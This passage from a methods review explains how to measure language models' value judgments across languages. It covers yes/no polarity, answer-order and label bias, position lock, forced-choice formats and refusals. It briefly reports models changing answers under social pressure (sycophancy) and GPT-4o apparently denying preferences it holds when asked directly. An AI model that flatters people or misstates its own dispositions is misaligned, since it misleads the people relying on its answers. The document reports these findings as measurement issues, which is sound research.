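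A separate rule for each language wouldn't fix this problem. The next table shows how often the opening word followed the polarity-based rule, judged by what the sentence asserted and averaged over the eight models. A score of 1 means "yes" always affirmed the term in the question, and 0 means it always confirmed the negative. The English questions in the table represent similar constructions in the other languages.

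| Language | "Don't you think it was wrong?" | "Wasn't it wrong?" | "Do you not oppose it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| French | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Japanese | 0.80 | no matching question | 0.42 |
| Korean | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

What "yes" means depends as much on the question's construction as on the language. English is supposed to be polarity-based, yet when models answered "yes" to "Do you not oppose it?", they usually meant that they did not oppose it. Models also differed within a language. For the Japanese version of that question, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen mostly followed the polarity-based rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral mostly followed the truth-based one.

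### A model's profile across languages

The researchers used readouts that agree, plain questions and proposition letters, to test whether a model's profile stays recognisable when the language changes. Changing the model altered the judgments more than changing the language did. The average correlation was 0.88 for the same model in two languages and 0.81 for two models in the same language. The average difference per story was 0.10 for the same model and 0.15 for different models.

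Most of the correlation comes from patterns that all models share, such as condemning cruelty and accepting harmless acts. To isolate distinctive patterns, the researchers subtracted from each score the average of all models for that story in that language, and then each model's own average. For 39 of the 48 profiles, the closest match was then the same model's profile in another language, compared with about five expected by chance.

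This is strong evidence that models have recognisable patterns of judgment, but it doesn't show that language has no effect. The subtraction removes any shift that a language causes in all models alike, whether the shift comes from a bad translation or a real effect of the language. On the unadjusted differences per story, 30 of 48 profiles matched. With free sentences as the readout, only 15 of 48 matched, perhaps because those scores were mostly 0 or 1 and could not show gradual differences well. Consistency also varied between models, with correlations between the adjusted profiles ranging from 0.69 to 0.97 for GPT-6.1 sol and from 0.14 to 0.50 for Qwen.

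### What depends on the judge and the stories

The sentence readings rely on one judge model, which was also one of the eight models tested. Two other judge models agreed with it on 95.5% and 97.2% of the replies they checked. Native readers agreed with it on 95.5% of 400 replies in Chinese, English, German and Japanese, but nobody checked the Korean and French replies.

Cases where the opening word conflicts with the sentence are a harder test of the judge. In these cases, three judge configurations with more reasoning agreed with the original reading of the sentence 93–96% of the time after negative questions, but only about half the time after plain questions. The judge's errors therefore explain part of the 3.3% disagreement after plain questions, but very little of the 31.3% after negative ones.

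A comparison without a judge leads to the same conclusion. Profiles built by applying fixed rules to the opening words and to the proposition letters had a median correlation of 0.93 after plain questions and 0.70 after negative ones. The judge excluded unclear free sentences, those that took both sides or no position, so only 85% were scored. If a model hedges more in one language, its profile omits part of that difference.

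The choice of stories affects the identity result more. For acceptable acts, the correlation was 0.79 for the same model in two languages and 0.69 for different models in one language. For contested acts, the figures were 0.70 and 0.62. For clear violations, they were 0.43 and 0.46. The same-model advantage disappeared there because nearly every model condemned nearly every act. A test of mostly obvious wrongs would show little difference between models or between languages.

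### Choosing the question and the readout

A tester should ask plain questions and reverse them with an opposite term, such as "oppose" for "support", rather than with "not". Native speakers should check that the terms are real opposites in each language. The tester should present both keyings to the model equally often and report the keying bias for each language next to the judgment. This doubles the number of prompts, but a tester can offset this by drawing fewer repeated answers per prompt, since repeats add little after the first few.

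Huang and colleagues recommend reading the model's answer as a whole sentence or as letters attached to explicit propositions, with the letters balanced over both keyings and both orders. A bare "yes" or "no" to a plain question is acceptable if both keyings are available. To compare a model with human respondents, the tester has to keep the official wording, even if it is one-sided or negative. The tester can also run a plain version in both keyings and check whether the gap between languages has the same sign and a similar size in both versions.

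## Answer order and answer labels

In multiple-choice items, order bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the list, and label bias is a preference for an answer because of its letter or number. Answer A usually comes first, so a model that keeps choosing it may favour the letter, the top of the list, or both. Like the habit of agreeing, either bias can be stronger in one language than in another.

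### Measuring the two biases separately

Swapping the answers while the letters stay in alphabetical order changes both the position and the letter of each answer. To separate position bias from letter bias, a tester has to vary the letters independently of position. With two answers, X and Y, this gives four arrangements. The table shows how often a hypothetical model chooses X in each.

| | X has the label A | X has the label B |
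|---|---|---|
| X comes first | 75% | 55% |
| X comes second | 65% | 45% |

The average of the four cells, 60%, estimates the model's preference for X itself. X averages 65% in first place and 55% in second, so the order bias is 10 points. It averages 70% with the label A and 50% with the label B, so the label bias is 20 points.

An ordinary test that reverses the answer order covers only the top left and bottom right cells, and shows a combined bias of 30 points. If this model instead favoured the label A by 20 points and the last place by 20 points, those two cells would be equal, and the test would detect neither bias. Averaging the two ordinary orders still removes both biases from the score, so a tester needs all four arrangements only to find out where the bias comes from.

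### From random answers to a preference for letters

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) provided early evidence by putting 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models and measuring the probabilities they gave to the answer letters. With the answers in their original order, a question's content hardly affected how widely base models spread probability across the answers. The spread was similar for a question about the person's sex, where the American population divides almost evenly, and one about whether the person had given birth in the past year, where most people answer "no".

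The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders, or over a sample where there were too many. The averages for base models were close to uniform, with about the same probability on every answer, whatever the question. Those for instruction-tuned models varied more between questions but were still closer to uniform than to the American population. GPT-4 was the closest match, but even its answers were nearer to the census than to the uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions. Open models gave similar results on questions from the World Values Survey.

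A model that always picks the answer labeled A will produce a uniform distribution once its answers are averaged over all orders, because each answer appears under A equally often. The result therefore doesn't show that the models held balanced opinions, because many of them may not have used the content of the answers.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested open base models by varying each answer's position and letter label independently. Order bias and label bias both appeared on most questions, but label bias was more common, and order bias shrank more as models grew. They suspected that models favour "A" because it often begins an English sentence. When they replaced the label B with I, another common opening word, small models favoured I. Using labels that are about equally common, such as R, S and N, reduced label bias somewhat but increased order bias.

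Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, also traced much of models' sensitivity to answer order to the letters that label the answers. They tested 20 models on knowledge questions, where researchers can move the correct answer and measure how the score changes. Llama 30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D.

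To test whether models favor certain letters or certain positions, the researchers measured how often a model was right when the correct answer had each of the four letters, then took the standard deviation of the four rates. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that A could appear anywhere in the list, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and the model wrote out its chosen answer. Telling the model that the options were in random order didn't help.

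Labels don't explain all of the imbalance. For two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased it on two of the three tests, perhaps because order bias and label bias had partly cancelled each other out. Removing the letters also means the model has to produce or score a whole answer instead of a letter, so some of the improvement may come from that change.

### What tests of newer models found

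Order and label effects are smaller in many newer models, but they can differ greatly between languages. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to knowledge questions under A, B, C and D in turn. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions. The models were told to think step by step, but their built-in reasoning modes were off.

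| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

A tester who checked GPT-5.2 only in English would have missed the large effect in Chinese. The other languages had smaller samples of 1,425 questions each, but chance alone would produce a gap of only about two points. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed much less bias with its built-in reasoning mode on.

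Order bias, like keying bias, is largest where a model is nearly undecided, so value questions may be more vulnerable to it than knowledge questions. In Huang's moral dilemmas, the direction of the order bias depended on the answer format. In yes/no questions, the Claude models with a sizeable order bias favoured the last answer and the Gemini models favoured the first. With other labels, the same model could favour the opposite position.

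GPT-5 mini was similarly inconsistent in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models change their answers under pressure. Most order effects there were small, but this model favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its answer freely and the last by 23.3 points in yes/no form. A tester therefore can't measure the bias in one format and subtract it from scores in another. Patterns known from human surveys can't be used to correct the scores either, because none of the nine older models in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) followed them on all five biases tested.

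The average result can stay stable while individual answers change with the order of the options. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a social-bias test with three answer options, including "unknown". Using a single order instead of all three rotations changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by 0.21 points. But on 7.8% of the items, the model switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer depending only on the order.

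Reasoning often reduces order bias, though it may leave other biases in place. In Huang's tests, maximum reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's order bias from 0.13 to 0.02, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, but the model's preference for the word "no" remained. A reasoning setting also doesn't guarantee that a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

### How a fixed order creates or hides a language difference

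Suppose a tester asks a model, in English and in Korean, to choose between value X and value Y. The table shows the percentage of replies that choose X, with two hypothetical results for Korean.

| | X listed first | X listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Korean, case 1 | 62% | 58% | 60% |
| Korean, case 2 | 75% | 65% | 70% |

In case 1, a tester who always lists X first finds that the model chooses X 13 points more often in English than in Korean, while one who always lists it second finds that the model chooses X 13 points more often in Korean. Averaged over both orders, the model chooses X 60% of the time in each language, so the whole gap comes from the stronger order effect in English.

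In case 2, the tester who lists X first finds no difference, because the model chooses X 75% of the time in both languages. Averaged over both orders, the rate is ten points higher in Korean. In English, the model's preference for X is weaker and its bias towards the first answer is stronger, and these differences happen to cancel when X is listed first.

Averaging over both orders is an example of counterbalancing, which means presenting each answer equally often in each position or under each label. If e stands for half the difference between a language's results in the two orders, the relationship is

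gap with X first = gap between averages + (e in English − e in Korean)

In case 1 this gives 13 = 0 + (15 − 2), and in case 2 it gives 0 = −10 + (15 − 5). Only the difference between the two order effects changes the measured gap. If a model favoured the first answer equally in both languages, a fixed order would still give the right gap, though both percentages would be too high.

The risk is greater if the answers that count towards a score mostly appear in the same position. Didenko and colleagues used a fixed order in their English–Russian benchmark. They could classify the options in 141 of its items, and the counted answer came second in 129 of these and first in the other 12. If a model chose the second option 5 percentage points more often in Russian than in English, regardless of the option's content, its score on these items would be about 4 points higher in Russian (5 × (129 −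 12)/141). A pilot had found no substantial order effects, but its records don't include the sample size or effect sizes. The researchers plan to repeat part of the test in both orders.

### Comparing the remedies

The cheapest adequate remedy depends on the number of answers. The table compares four methods for an item with n unordered answers.

| Method | Arrangements needed | What it corrects | What remains |
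|---|---|---|---|
| Full permutation | n! (2 for two answers, 24 for four) | Preferences for places and labels, and effects of neighbouring answers | Little beyond chance, but the cost grows very quickly |
| Cyclic permutation | n | Preferences for places and labels | Effects of neighbouring answers |
| Random order for each draw | No fixed number | The same as full permutation, on average | Chance imbalance between the orders |
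| No labels | 1 | Label bias | Order bias, and a changed readout |

Full permutation uses every possible order. Five answers have 120 orders, the number that Labat and colleagues tested in work discussed later. Cyclic permutation moves the top answer to the bottom each time, so ABCD becomes BCDA, then CDAB, then DABC. Every answer appears once in each place, but B directly follows A in three of the four lists. If a model judges an answer partly by the one before it, the rotations don't balance that effect. Zheng and colleagues got similar results from other sets with the same number of orders, which suggests that such effects were minor in their tests. With two answers, full and cyclic permutation are the same.

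Counterbalancing doesn't require more calls, since a tester who planned 20 draws of a two-answer item can make ten in each order. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which models judged pairs of texts. Splitting a fixed number of draws between both orders, instead of making them all in one order, raised agreement with human judges from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT.

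Choosing the order at random for each draw is slightly worse than an exact split. In 20 draws, the share with X first typically misses 50% by about 11 points. With the English order effect of 30 points, this adds an error of about 3.4 points to one item. These errors mostly cancel over many items, but an exact split avoids them without extra draws.

Removing the labels is the weakest of these remedies for a value survey. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) gives indirect evidence for this. When models wrote multiple-choice questions without letters, they put the correct answer first even more often. Zheng and colleagues advise against removing labels because it usually lowered accuracy.

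They propose another way to save calls, which is to estimate the model's preference for each letter on a few items and correct the rest. The method assumes that

observed probability ∝ preference for the letter × preference for the content

In the English example, the odds of choosing the first answer are 75:25 when it is X and 55:45 when it is Y. The geometric mean of these odds is 1.91, so the model would choose the first answer 66% of the time if the contents were equally attractive. Dividing the 75:25 odds by 1.91 gives corrected odds of 1.57 for X, or a share of 61%, close to the 60% obtained by averaging X's share over the two orders.

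Researchers have to estimate this correction separately in each language. In Korean case 1, the preference for the first answer is only 52%, and the correct adjustment gives 60% for X. Applying the English adjustment to the Korean answers would give 46% and create a false gap of about 15 points. The method also requires answer probabilities, which Zheng and colleagues had to approximate for GPT-3.5 Turbo with 100 replies per question.

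### Ordered scales

Rotating the answers doesn't suit a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Rotation can produce the order "disagree", "strongly disagree", "strongly agree", "agree", which is no longer a natural scale, and a model may respond to the strange format. For such items, complete reversal is the only reordering that keeps the answers in a sensible sequence.

Reversing the answer order balances a bias toward the beginning or end of the list, but the middle answer on a five-point scale stays in the middle. A model biased toward the middle position will look moderate in both orders. Reversal also doesn't remove acquiescence, because a model that tends to agree can still pick "agree" when it appears lower in the list.

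Numbers make the problem harder because they can have their own meaning. If 1 means "very happy" and 4 means "not at all happy", a tester can reverse the list and keep each number with its words, or keep the list order and renumber the answers. The model may react to an answer's position in the first case and to the size of its number in the second. Testing the original, each change alone, and both changes together gives four versions.

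The effect of reversing the answer scale varies widely. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested a small model with about 3.5 billion parameters and found that its average answers under the original and reversed scales differed by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that small models showed systematic order effects on four-option opinion questions, but that reversing an agreement scale generally had no significant effect. In *Stance Drift* (2026), an overall score changed only from 0.570 to 0.584 after reversal, although changes in individual items may have cancelled out.

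A sensible default is to show the answer scale in each direction for half of the draws and convert the answers back to the original scale before averaging. For a comparison with human respondents, the tester should also report the result in the official order. Reversing the scale can't correct for differences in its wording between the two languages.

### When a balanced average hides a locked model

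Counterbalancing removes a bias from the average, but the average can then look like an opinion the model never expressed. Suppose a model answers "B" every time regardless of the content, a pattern called position lock. If X is B in half of the prompts and Y is B in the other half, the model chooses X exactly 50% of the time and looks neutral between the two values.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this pattern in some widely used models. They gave nine models from five companies 18 dilemmas in Korean, each a choice between two values, such as candour and care, or tradition and innovation. The models had to answer with a single letter, and each answered every dilemma 40 times, 20 with the options in each order.

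For each dilemma, P is the share of replies that chose a particular one of the two values. The researchers summarised how firmly a model chose with an index they call extremity:

extremity = average of 2 × |P − 0.5|

A model that always chooses the same value in each dilemma scores 1, and one that divides its choices evenly scores 0. A dilemma counted as locked if most replies gave the same letter in both orders. In one dilemma between fairness and total benefit, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 replies, so its P was exactly 0.50. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options changed places, and its P was 0.93.

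The table shows the results for all nine models. The last column is the share of dilemmas without a lock.

| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas | Share not locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 of 18 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 of 18 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 of 18 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 of 18 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 of 18 | 0.78 |
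| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 of 18 | 0.89 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 of 18 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 of 18 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 of 18 | 1.00 |

Across the nine models, extremity and the share of locked dilemmas correlate at −0.986. Much of this correlation follows from how the two measures work. A fully locked dilemma has a P of 0.50 and adds nothing to extremity, so a model with 11 locked dilemmas out of 18 can hardly score above 0.39. This ceiling is approximate because a dilemma can count as locked on a bare majority, which is how DeepSeek scored slightly above zero. If models choose firmly whenever they respond to the content, the two measures have to move in opposite directions. Won and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the correlation as a significance test.

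Some apparent locks are also due to chance. A model that picks A or B at random will have the same majority letter in both orders 34% of the time, or in about 6 of 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 locks are far above that level. Opus's 11 are also above it (p ≈ 0.017), but Sonnet's 9 are not clearly so (p ≈ 0.12).

However, counting majorities discards useful information. A model answering at random would give the same letter in all 40 replies to a dilemma far less than once in a billion tries, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the lock in the fairness dilemma. A better measure for each item is the difference between the share choosing X when it comes first and the share choosing X when it comes second. The difference is 100 percentage points for a complete lock and 30 for the invented English example.

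### Position lock under different access settings

The way the researchers accessed a model changed how often it locked. They measured Opus through Anthropic's subscription command-line program, through the API, and through the API with reasoning at maximum effort. The locked share fell from 0.61 to 0.39 to 0.22, while extremity went from 0.34 to 0.66 to 0.64. DeepSeek went from completely locked to a locked share of 0.22 when the researchers replaced a restricted client with direct access and reasoning. The low extremity readings therefore didn't show that these models were neutral.

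The cause of the improvement is less clear. Reasoning was off in Opus's first two settings, so it can't explain the jump in extremity from 0.34 to 0.66. Adding general instructions for agents to the API prompt changed Opus's P by 0.17 per dilemma on average, but didn't reproduce the results from the command-line program. Even at maximum effort, Opus reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts. The last drop in its locked share, from 0.39 to 0.22, is a difference of three dilemmas, so chance may have contributed.

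Later models still locked occasionally. With reasoning allowed, Claude Opus 5 locked on 3 of the 18 dilemmas in Korean. In a separate English test, it locked on at most one dilemma at each effort level. Language could explain the difference, but the reasoning settings also differed, and a gap of two or three dilemmas is small.

### What the Korean–English comparison shows

Won and colleagues translated the dilemmas into English and repeated the test with every model except DeepSeek, using the same access route for each model as before. P changed by about 0.20 per dilemma on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.26 across models. Each model favoured one value in Korean and the other in English on between two and six of the 18 dilemmas.

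Chance can't account for a shift of this size, because two sets of 40 replies from an unchanged model would differ by at most about 0.09 per dilemma on average. GPT-5.5's answers differed by 0.008 between two access routes in Korean, compared with 0.22 between Korean and English. But the test used one translation and no reworded versions in either language, so it doesn't show how much of the shift is due to language.

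For Opus, switching from the command-line program to the API changed P by 0.31 on average, more than switching languages did (0.20). A researcher who used a different access route for each language could easily mistake the route's effect for an effect of language. Behaviour can also differ between languages when the route is the same. In another test with identical settings, Opus reasoned on 562 of 720 prompts in English but 150 of 717 in Korean. If reasoning makes a lock less likely, language can affect the score by changing how often the model reasons, even when its values are the same.

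A lock can also create or hide a difference between balanced averages. Suppose a model chooses X 90% of the time in English but always answers "B" in Korean. The averages are 90% and 50%. The 40-point gap looks like a large difference in values, but the Korean answers contain no information about them. If the model locks in both languages, both averages are 50% and its values appear identical across the two languages.

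Testers need to report the lock rate, and the rate expected by chance, beside the average for each language. They can then repeat the comparison using only items that aren't locked in either language. For the 7 dilemmas on which Opus did not lock, extremity was 0.62, compared with 0.34 for all 18. These unlocked items show how the model chose when it responded to the content, but they can't replace the full result because selecting them favours items on which the model has a firm preference.

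Items whose P crosses 0.50 give clearer evidence than a shift in the average, because a complete lock leaves P at 0.50. Small crossings can still happen by chance. When Won and colleagues compared models, they therefore also did a stricter count that included only dilemmas where the two values of P were on opposite sides of 0.50 and each more than 0.1 away from it. A comparison between languages can use the same rule, with a wider margin if there are fewer than 40 replies per item.

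## Forced choice, refusal and free-text answers

A model that answers "B" even when the order of the two values is swapped may have no preference between them, but a test that accepts only "A" or "B" can't record this directly. The tester can add a neutral option, let the model reason first, or drop the options and ask for a free-text answer. Each change can shift the answers, possibly more in one language than in another.

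### Five formats

The table lists the formats from most to least constrained, using one invented topic.

| Format | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One letter | "Should the rich pay more tax? Reply only A (yes) or B (no)." | Which side the model takes when it has to take one |
| Choice with a neutral option | The same question with "C: no preference" | Whether it takes a side when it doesn't have to |
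| Reasoning before a choice | The same question, with reasons first and a letter at the end | Which side it takes after writing out an argument |
| Free answer to the item | "What do you think about taxing the rich more?" | The position and reservations it expresses when someone asks for its opinion |
| Ordinary request | "Help me write a speech about the national budget." | Which considerations appear when nobody asks for an opinion |

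A study that offers a neutral option needs to report how often the model chooses it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" as answer options to a set of moral dilemmas, leaves those answers out when it ranks the model's values, and reports their rate separately. Without that rate, readers couldn't tell whether the ranking was based on every dilemma or only the few where the model took a side.

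Some tests fall between these formats. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), the model picks one of two tasks and then has to do it, so its choice has a consequence even though the format is still forced choice.

### Early criticism of forced answers

The criticism of forced formats starts with Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They found 12 papers that had given the Political Compass to language models, and ten of these used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. They then showed ten models the statements and answer options without telling them to choose. Four models gave no valid answer to any of the 62 statements, and a fifth gave one. The most compliant model gave valid answers to 76% of the statements.

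In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95% emphasised that the model couldn't express an opinion, but 63% gave arguments for both sides, 22% argued for one side and only 6% refused to answer. Stronger pressure didn't reliably produce valid answers. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the prompt made the Llama 2 models, which had followed plainer instructions, stop answering.

GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model then wrote short texts, such as blog posts, about each statement, still under instructions to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in its texts on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. This one-sided pattern suggests a general tendency, perhaps to agree more readily in the multiple-choice format, more than it suggests shifts on particular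 topics.

Free-text answers also depended on the prompt's wording. Across ten versions of the writing prompt, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 statements and Mistral on 10, compared with 23 and 14 in the multiple-choice format. Both models are now very old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people use them and limiting claims to the setting tested, advice that applies to any model.

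### World Values Survey items in four formats

In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked five models to answer as a married, well-educated man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. They used the ten items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map in four formats: the original options, the options in reverse, a free answer with instructions to take a clear stance, and a free answer inviting the model to "feel free to express yourself". They used GPT-4o to convert the free answers into positions on the survey scales, and concluded that models match human respondents better when the format doesn't force an answer.

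The averages vary more than that. The table gives the mean of the five models' published scores, where 100 means a perfect match with the country's survey answers.

| Persona and prompt language | Original options | Reversed options | Free, clear stance | Free, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, in English | 59 | 55 | 69 | 67 |
| German, in English | 69 | 71 | 60 | 72 |
| German, in German | 63 | 71 | 72 | 79 |
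| Bangladeshi, in English | 73 | 73 | 78 | 72 |

Unconstrained answers clearly helped with the American persona and with German prompts, but not consistently elsewhere. The two German rows matter most for comparing languages. The models matched German respondents 6 points better in English than in German with the original options, 7 points better in German than in English with unconstrained answers, and equally well in both languages with reversed options. A researcher who used only one format could have reached any of these three conclusions, depending on the format.

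With only ten items, one answer that moves from one end of its scale to the other changes a model's score by ten points. The content also changed with the format, so the improvement can't be credited to the format alone. In the original item, models rate how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, while in the free version they give an opinion on the statement "Abortion is always justifiable." The Bengali results are unusable because, for all five models, the scores in the last three formats repeat the English scores from the column to the left, which looks like a copying error.

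Kabir and colleagues also used Hofstede's questions and compared the order of the six dimension scores with the human data. Only three of the 100 correlations were positive and statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. All three came from free formats.

### Stability, prediction and steering

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell) tests three assumptions behind survey studies of models' cultural values: that answers stay the same when only the format changes, that a match on some cultural dimensions predicts a match on others, and that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular country. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

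The stability test used 180 opinion questions with human data from 15 countries. It reversed the answer scale and asked for either the number of an answer or its full text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is strong evidence against using a single format, but weaker evidence against surveys in general, because averaging over both directions of the scale removes part of the problem.

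A second stability test was closer to ordinary use. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters into pairs expressing opposite ends of one of Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. The models then rated 600 pairs. Their preferences still depended on the format, even though the task didn't ask about values. The table shows the largest effect of each format change on any of the six dimensions, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

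| Change | Largest effect | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons before the rating | 0.77 | Long-term or short-term orientation |
| Rating as a hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.37 | Long-term or short-term orientation |
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 0.17 | Indulgence or restraint |
| Using four, five or six answer points | 0.09 | Indulgence or restraint |

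The researchers used different formulas for two-way and three-way changes, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Some of the role's effect may also be reasonable, since an applicant and a manager can want different things from a letter. Reasoning had a large effect on some dimensions and almost none on others, such as power distance, where the effect was 0.015 and not significant.

To test the second assumption, the researchers had the models answer Hofstede's 24 questions as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions and checked whether fewer dimensions gave the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, agreement was close to chance for both the models and the human data. This is a reason to be cautious about generalising from a few of Hofstede's dimensions, but it doesn't show that models are less coherent than people. Differences between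 models may have affected the groups, because each model answered for only 13 of the countries.

Steering by prompt worked poorly, both with a persona prompt like the one in *Break the Checkbox* and with an automatically optimised prompt that included example answers. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as countries were from one another with the persona prompt, and 1.94 times as far with the optimised one. National averages lie closer together than single answers do, so some of this distance may come from comparing a model's individual answers with figures for whole populations.

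### When a forced choice reveals a weak preference

Khan and colleagues also reran part of a well-known study by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), *Utility Engineering*. The original study asked 23 models "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", followed by two outcomes and an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and fitted a utility to every outcome so that

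P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives a probability of 50% when two outcomes have equal average utilities. The researchers then used the utilities of different numbers of lives to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

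In the rerun, GPT-4o compared every pair of 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale. Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced format largely produced the apparent ranking.

The rerun covers one model and averages ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, so it doesn't refute the original calculation. The two results are also compatible, because a model that picks a neutral option when one is offered may still consistently favor one side when forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly, and a neutral option makes the denial easy.

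Mazeika and colleagues argue that forced choices can also reveal indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, picking whichever option was listed first. It always chose $10,000 over the car and always chose the car over $1,000. Somewhere between those amounts the two options should be about equally attractive, and averaging over both orders correctly gives 50–50. Across many models, this averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

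The argument works if the choice follows the content when the order changes, responds sensibly to higher or lower stakes, and predicts choices between other pairs. A small but steady lean that passes these checks is a weak preference that a neutral option would hide. The argument fails when the model gives the same letter for some other reason. For example, in the tests by Won and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 locked far less often with a different access route and reasoning, and its indifference is unlikely to have changed that much. A tester can raise and lower the stakes, as in the car example, to see whether the lock disappears on both sides.

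A weak preference, even a real one, only predicts what a model does when it has to choose. Testers who compare languages should therefore report both the forced-choice result and the rate of neutral answers. If a model forced to choose picks X 55% of the time in English and Y 55% of the time in Korean, but picks "no preference" 98% of the time in both languages when that option is available, the difference is real but will rarely matter in practice.

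### Refusals as missing data

If a model refuses at random, dropping the refusals only makes the result less precise. Dropping them can bias the result when the chance of a refusal depends on what the answer would have been. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

In an invented example, a model answers the same question about a proposal 100 times in each of two languages, A and B. If it never refused, it would support the proposal 60 times in each. In language B, however, its safety training makes it refuse to answer most of the times it would have opposed the proposal.

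| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Support without refusals | 60 | 60 |
| Refusals that replace support | 6 | 5 |
| Refusals that replace opposition | 4 | 30 |
| Recorded support and opposition | 54 and 36 | 55 and 10 |
| Support after dropping refusals | 60% | 85% |
| Support if each refusal counts as half | 59% | 73% |
| Lowest and highest possible support | 54–64% | 55–90% |

Dropping the refusals creates a gap of 25 points. Collecting more replies wouldn't help, because the same kind of reply would keep disappearing.

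*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts each unusable reply as half a vote for each option instead of dropping it. In the example, this shrinks the gap to about 14 points. But the rule treats every refusal as indifference, which can itself create a gap. If a model supports a proposal in 90% of its answers in both languages but refuses 40% of the time in only one, the rule gives 74% support in that language and 90% in the other.

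The last row of the table makes no assumption about the refusals, counting all of them first as opposition and then as support. Support in language B could be anywhere from 9 points lower to 36 points higher than in language A, so these replies don't show which language has more support. When such a range is entirely above or entirely below zero, the direction of the difference doesn't depend on how the refusals are treated.

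Refusals also tend to fall on particular topics. In *Break the Checkbox*, GPT-4o couldn't classify about 5–7% of the free-text answers for the German and American personas, but it classified all of those for the Bangladeshi and Philippine personas. Most of the unclassifiable answers were about God or abortion, two of the ten items behind the cultural map. Kabir and colleagues interpret these answers as reflecting secular societies that value individual choice. The answers could also come from a trained habit of avoiding these topics, which the Western personas bring out. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

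Testers should report the refusal rate for every language and, if possible, every item. They should count refusals, two-sided answers and formatting errors separately. A higher refusal rate in one language is a real difference in behaviour, but it isn't evidence of a different opinion. In some studies, models refused so often that researchers left them off the cultural map.

### When letter probabilities and written answers disagree

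Reading letter probabilities can be misleading. The letters always have some probability, so the method seems to avoid refusals. Bladon and Bent (2026) show the problem in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They asked small open models, in English, French and Chinese, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented international incidents.

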